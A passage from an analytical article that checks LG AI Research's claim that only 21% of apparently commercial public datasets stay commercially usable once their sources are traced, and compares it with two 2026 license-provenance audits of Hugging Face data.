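LG says its database covers more than 20,000 open datasets. The 2025 survey had 3,612 targets, but with their dependencies it covered 17,429 entities, of which roughly 8,300 were datasets. The number of datasets has therefore more than doubled if LG's new figure counts only datasets, but if the figure also includes websites and tools, the total has grown by about 15%.

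On November 4, 2026, the agent won an award in the name of the chair of Korea's national intellectual property commission, at a copyright technology conference hosted by the culture ministry. Coverage of the award repeats LG's performance figures and doesn't mention a separate test by the judges.

LG also intends to make money from the agent. The NEXUS website offers compliance consulting and help with installing such systems. In June 2026, LG and Yulchon were showing a beta version of a commercial platform and planned to launch it in September. Lee suggested that companies could use it to check the training data of models they want to adopt, and that investors could use it to check the legal risks of AI companies.

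It isn't clear whether the launch went ahead. In September LG announced plans to sell its EXAONE models outside the group, as 김 (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원 "엑사원 외부 공급 계획…프런티어 모델 도전 병행"*. In November it still described supplying the agent to large technology companies and law firms as a future plan. LG would not disclose when supply would begin or how large the business would be, as 김 (2026) of the Electronic Times reported in *LG AI 엑사원, 저작권 검증비 1000분의 1로…빅테크·로펌 시장 노린다*.

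LG therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that dataset licenses are unreliable. It chose the criteria and weights, trained the agent, published the 21% figure, and now offers to help companies with that problem. Law firms that work on the service have a similar interest. This doesn't make the figure wrong, and LG also has a reason not to be too strict, since its own researchers are supposed to give up every dataset it puts in class C. How much that restrains LG depends on how much data it has actually given up, which it hasn't disclosed.

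## How many public datasets are commercially usable

LG's 21% figure comes from Kim and colleagues' survey of 3,612 public datasets. The survey covered the 3,000 most-downloaded datasets on Hugging Face as of September 9, 2024, and the 612 from the Data Provenance Initiative.

### The datasets in the survey

The agent followed the 3,612 targets to another 13,817 entities, for a total of 17,429. About 34% of the additions were other datasets, and 26% were AI models, software and platforms. The remaining 40% were content providers and vaguely described sources.

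The agent found dependencies for 2,086 of the targets (57.8%). It found license terms for 8,072 entities, or 46% of the total. MIT, Apache 2.0 and two Creative Commons licenses were common among these, and about a third had custom terms. LG had to rate the legal risk of the other 54% without license terms.

Download counts are a sensible way to find datasets that people use, but they don't give a random sample of public datasets. The list also includes datasets that developers mostly use to test models rather than train them, such as the exam collections AGIEval and ArabicMMLU. A few datasets appear next to what looks like a smaller copy, with "10percent" added to the name, so one restricted source can count against the same material twice.

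### From 2,852 datasets to 605

Kim and colleagues rated 2,852 datasets as commercially usable based on each dataset's own terms, but only 605 of them (21.21%) after taking their sources into account. The other 2,247 (78.79%) fell to class B or C. These percentages cover only the datasets that initially looked commercially usable, not all public datasets. A low class is an estimate of risk and doesn't establish that using a dataset is illegal.

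It is hard to tell which datasets the 2,852 are. They can't all be on LG's target list of "3,612 major datasets", although Sohn and colleagues imply this by giving the number shortly after describing LG's analysis of that list. A dataset without dependencies keeps its individual class, and only 2,086 targets had dependencies. If all 2,852 datasets were targets, at least 766 of them would have no dependencies and would still be commercially usable at the end, but LG counted only 605.

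Judging by the paper's class counts, the 21% almost certainly describes a different group, entities with at least one dependency. Of the 5,534 such entities, the individual ratings put 135 in A-1, 1,651 in A-2 and 1,066 in A-3, which adds up to exactly 2,852. At least 766 of those 2,852 are therefore entities that the agent found while tracing the targets.

The figure leaves out every dataset for which the agent found no sources, and including them could change it a lot. If the 1,526 targets without dependencies got class A as often as the entities with dependencies did (52%), about 786 of them would start in class A and stay there. At LG's rates, about 1,075 of the other targets would start in class A and 228 would stay. In total, 1,014 of 1,861 apparently commercial targets would stay in class A, or about 54%.

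The paper doesn't give the share for the target list, so it could be higher or lower. LG could reply that many of these datasets have no known sources only because nobody recorded them, so their good ratings mean little. That is a fair reason to call those datasets unknown, but not to apply the 21% to them.

### 605 or 360

The headline's figure of 605 is a bigger problem because it doesn't match the ratings in the latest version of the paper, from March 2025. The aggregate ratings there appear to put only 360 entities in class A, and no combination of the counts for the seven classes adds up to 605. Taking a dataset's sources into account can only lower its rating, so all 360 should be among the original 2,852, and the surviving share would be 12.6%.

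LG may have counted the 605 at a different time, or used a test of commercial use other than class A. If 360 is correct, even fewer datasets are commercially usable than LG's headline figure indicates, so the discrepancy doesn't support the view that LG is too pessimistic. But readers can't reproduce the paper's most quoted number from its own data.

LG has also changed its description of the 2,852. In its ethics report for 2025, LG AI Research calls them datasets with labels such as MIT or Apache that seem to permit commercial use. In the paper, they appear to be the entities whose individual class was A, which depends on 14 criteria. A dataset with an MIT label gets an individual class of C-2 if it very probably contains personal data, and custom terms don't rule out an A. The published figures are not enough to work out how many MIT and Apache datasets keep their commercial rating.

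### Why datasets lose class A

LG AI Research says the datasets that failed contained either web content crawled without authorization or AI-generated output that the AI tool's customers aren't allowed to use to build competing models. The paper gives no breakdown of reasons to support this, and a dataset can fail under LG's scoring rules for much milder reasons.

Suppose the website's owner in the earlier example of a question-and-answer dataset had never sued anyone. The dataset would lose 1.07 points instead of 1.47, all for unclear terms, ordinary crawling and the chance that a model repeats some of the text. Its score of 3.93 would put it in B-1, and therefore among the 79%, even though nobody has prohibited anything.

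Missing license terms are another likely cause, because a single source without a clear license limits everything built on it to B-1 at best. Across all entities, 46% have license terms. If each source independently had that chance, a dataset with two sources would have terms for both about 21% of the time. Missing terms alone could therefore plausibly cause a drop of this size, although real sources aren't independent and the match with LG's figure is a coincidence.

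LG's headline combines datasets whose owners forbid commercial use with datasets whose terms are unclear. A company's lawyers may well want to avoid the second group too, but a developer can sometimes clarify the terms by writing to the owner.

### Inversions

An inversion occurs when LG rates a dataset safer than one of its sources. Kim and colleagues give the example of a class A-2 dataset that contains no identifiable personal information and is under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons license that allows commercial use with credit to the author. One of its sources contains personal information and has a license that forbids commercial use. A developer who checked only the dataset's own license would miss both problems.

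Of the 5,534 entities with dependencies, 4,671 (84.4%) had at least one inversion. This figure overstates the problem, because a difference on any one of LG's 14 criteria was enough. On revocation, for example, the Apache 2.0 license scores 5 because it is explicitly irrevocable, while the MIT license scores 4 because it doesn't mention revocation. An Apache dataset with an MIT source would have an inversion, although the difference is worth only 0.03 points and few lawyers would worry about it.

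A derived dataset can also deserve a better score than its source. If a creator deletes all the names from a collection of customer reviews, the new dataset carries less privacy risk than the original. LG's method would still treat the better score as a warning sign.

The paper's analysis by criterion is stronger evidence for LG. Inversions were most common for the license to use the data, followed by the right to modify it. Both are central to whether a company can train on a dataset, so at least some inversions concern serious matters.

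Kim and colleagues also compared overall classes across 25,266 direct links between an entity and one of its sources. They found no inversion in 8,952 links, which leaves 16,314, or 64.6%. They report 62.6%, presumably by mistake, and describe it as the chance that a source's legal risk doesn't show up in the dataset built from it. But the percentage covers all links, including those to sources with no notable risk. The chance they describe should be calculated only from links to risky sources, and would probably be higher.

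### Redistribution breaches

LG used the same 25,266 links to estimate how often dataset creators redistribute material without the right to do so. It counted 9,905 breaches, or 39% of the links. In 8,268 cases, LG had rated the source as "not permitted" for redistribution. In the other 1,637, the source's license allowed redistribution, but the new dataset didn't meet its conditions. The main condition was share-alike, which requires anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same license.

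The paper's main text describes the 8,268 cases as express prohibitions, but its appendix defines them more broadly, to include sources that "may be interpreted as lacking sufficient rights". A web page with no license can therefore count as "not permitted" even if its owner has never objected to its use. The owner keeps copyright by default, so LG has a reason to be cautious, but if the count includes any such pages, creators ignored fewer than 8,268 explicit bans.

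LG rated 10,917 entities as free to redistribute, with or without conditions, but its agent found license terms for only 8,072. At least 2,845 entities were therefore rated redistributable even though the agent found no terms for them. Some may be in the public domain, but the paper doesn't explain the rest.

LG's entity count also conflicts with its stated exclusions. Kim and colleagues write that they left out AI models, software and platforms because these aren't part of the data itself. That should have removed about 3,500 entities, yet the three redistribution categories still add up to all 17,429. If LG also kept the links to these tools, some of the 9,905 breaches involve sources that the dataset doesn't contain, such as a translation program that the dataset's creator used but didn't redistribute.

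Finally, LG assumed that creators had always given the credit their sources' licenses require. The 9,905 therefore does not count cases where someone copied MIT or CC-BY material without naming the author.

### Two audits from 2026

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) at Queen's University in Canada examined datasets on Hugging Face, the models that developers trained on them, and the GitHub applications that use those models. They selected 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. These licenses are permissive, but anyone who redistributes the work must keep the license text and the copyright notice. The team used a license scanner to check whether each item came with both.

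| | Items checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Hugging Face models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GitHub applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The gap probably comes largely from how the two websites record licenses. A license on GitHub is normally a file in the project, while Hugging Face lets uploaders declare one in the description of a dataset or model. Large organizations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 items from 15 prominent organizations, only seven had both the license text and the notice.

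Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents it is unclear what permission a user has. That may be too pessimistic for many datasets, because a creator who chooses "MIT" from a menu presumably means to let people use the work, and a court might well hold the creator to that choice. The audit found missing documents, which is a different problem from the one LG studied. A dataset could have all its documents and still contain text that its creator had no right to share, or lack them even though the creator wrote everything in it.

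The results cast doubt on LG's assumption about credit. The team found 58 links between a fully documented dataset and a model trained on it, and the model's developers kept the dataset's copyright notice in only 16. This is a small sample, and it concerns models rather than new datasets. But if dataset creators are equally careless, LG's count leaves out many breaches of attribution terms.

Later in the year, the team examined whether license restrictions survive as data moves from dataset to model to application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 of these chains and sorted the licenses by the obligations they impose. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared license. ImageNet-1K, a widely used image collection, had no declared license on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it had one.

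The researchers then analyzed the 87,639 chains in which every item had a recognizable license. When the dataset had a permissive license, the application at the end of the chain also had one 95.1% of the time. Each category of license with stronger obligations carried through to the application less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, for instance, were present at the start of 15,678 chains and reached the application in 739. None of the 89 models trained on the image dataset wukong100m kept the dataset's ban on commercial use.

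Most developers seem to choose a permissive license whatever the data's terms are, so data that starts with a permissive label will usually end with one. The 95.1% is therefore not evidence that developers respect permissive licenses. The contrast with the other categories suggests that a downstream label carries very little information about upstream restrictions.

It is less clear how many of the lost labels reflect legal violations. Courts haven't settled whether a model is an adaptation of its training data, so a share-alike license on a dataset may not bind the model. An application that downloads a model from Hugging Face at runtime may also never redistribute it. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels, not the legal status behind them.

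Both audits support LG's claim that license labels are misleading, and Jewitt and colleagues write that their measurements support the premise of LG's paper. But neither audit can confirm LG's 21% figure. LG traced datasets back to their sources, while the Queen's team followed them forward into models and applications. The team also didn't rate any dataset for commercial use, and it could study only the roughly 7% of Hugging Face models whose developers had declared their training data.

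The closest independent comparison is the Data Provenance Initiative's later audit, in which 45% of text datasets had a commercial license but a restricted source. That percentage is of all text datasets, including those with no commercial license, so it isn't directly comparable with LG's 79%.

Nobody appears to have repeated LG's survey or published a detailed critique of it. An outside team could check some of the ratings, because the paper names all 3,612 targets and NEXUS shows the sources that LG found for them. To check the headline result, the team would also need lists of the entities that make up the 2,852 and the 605, which the paper doesn't provide.
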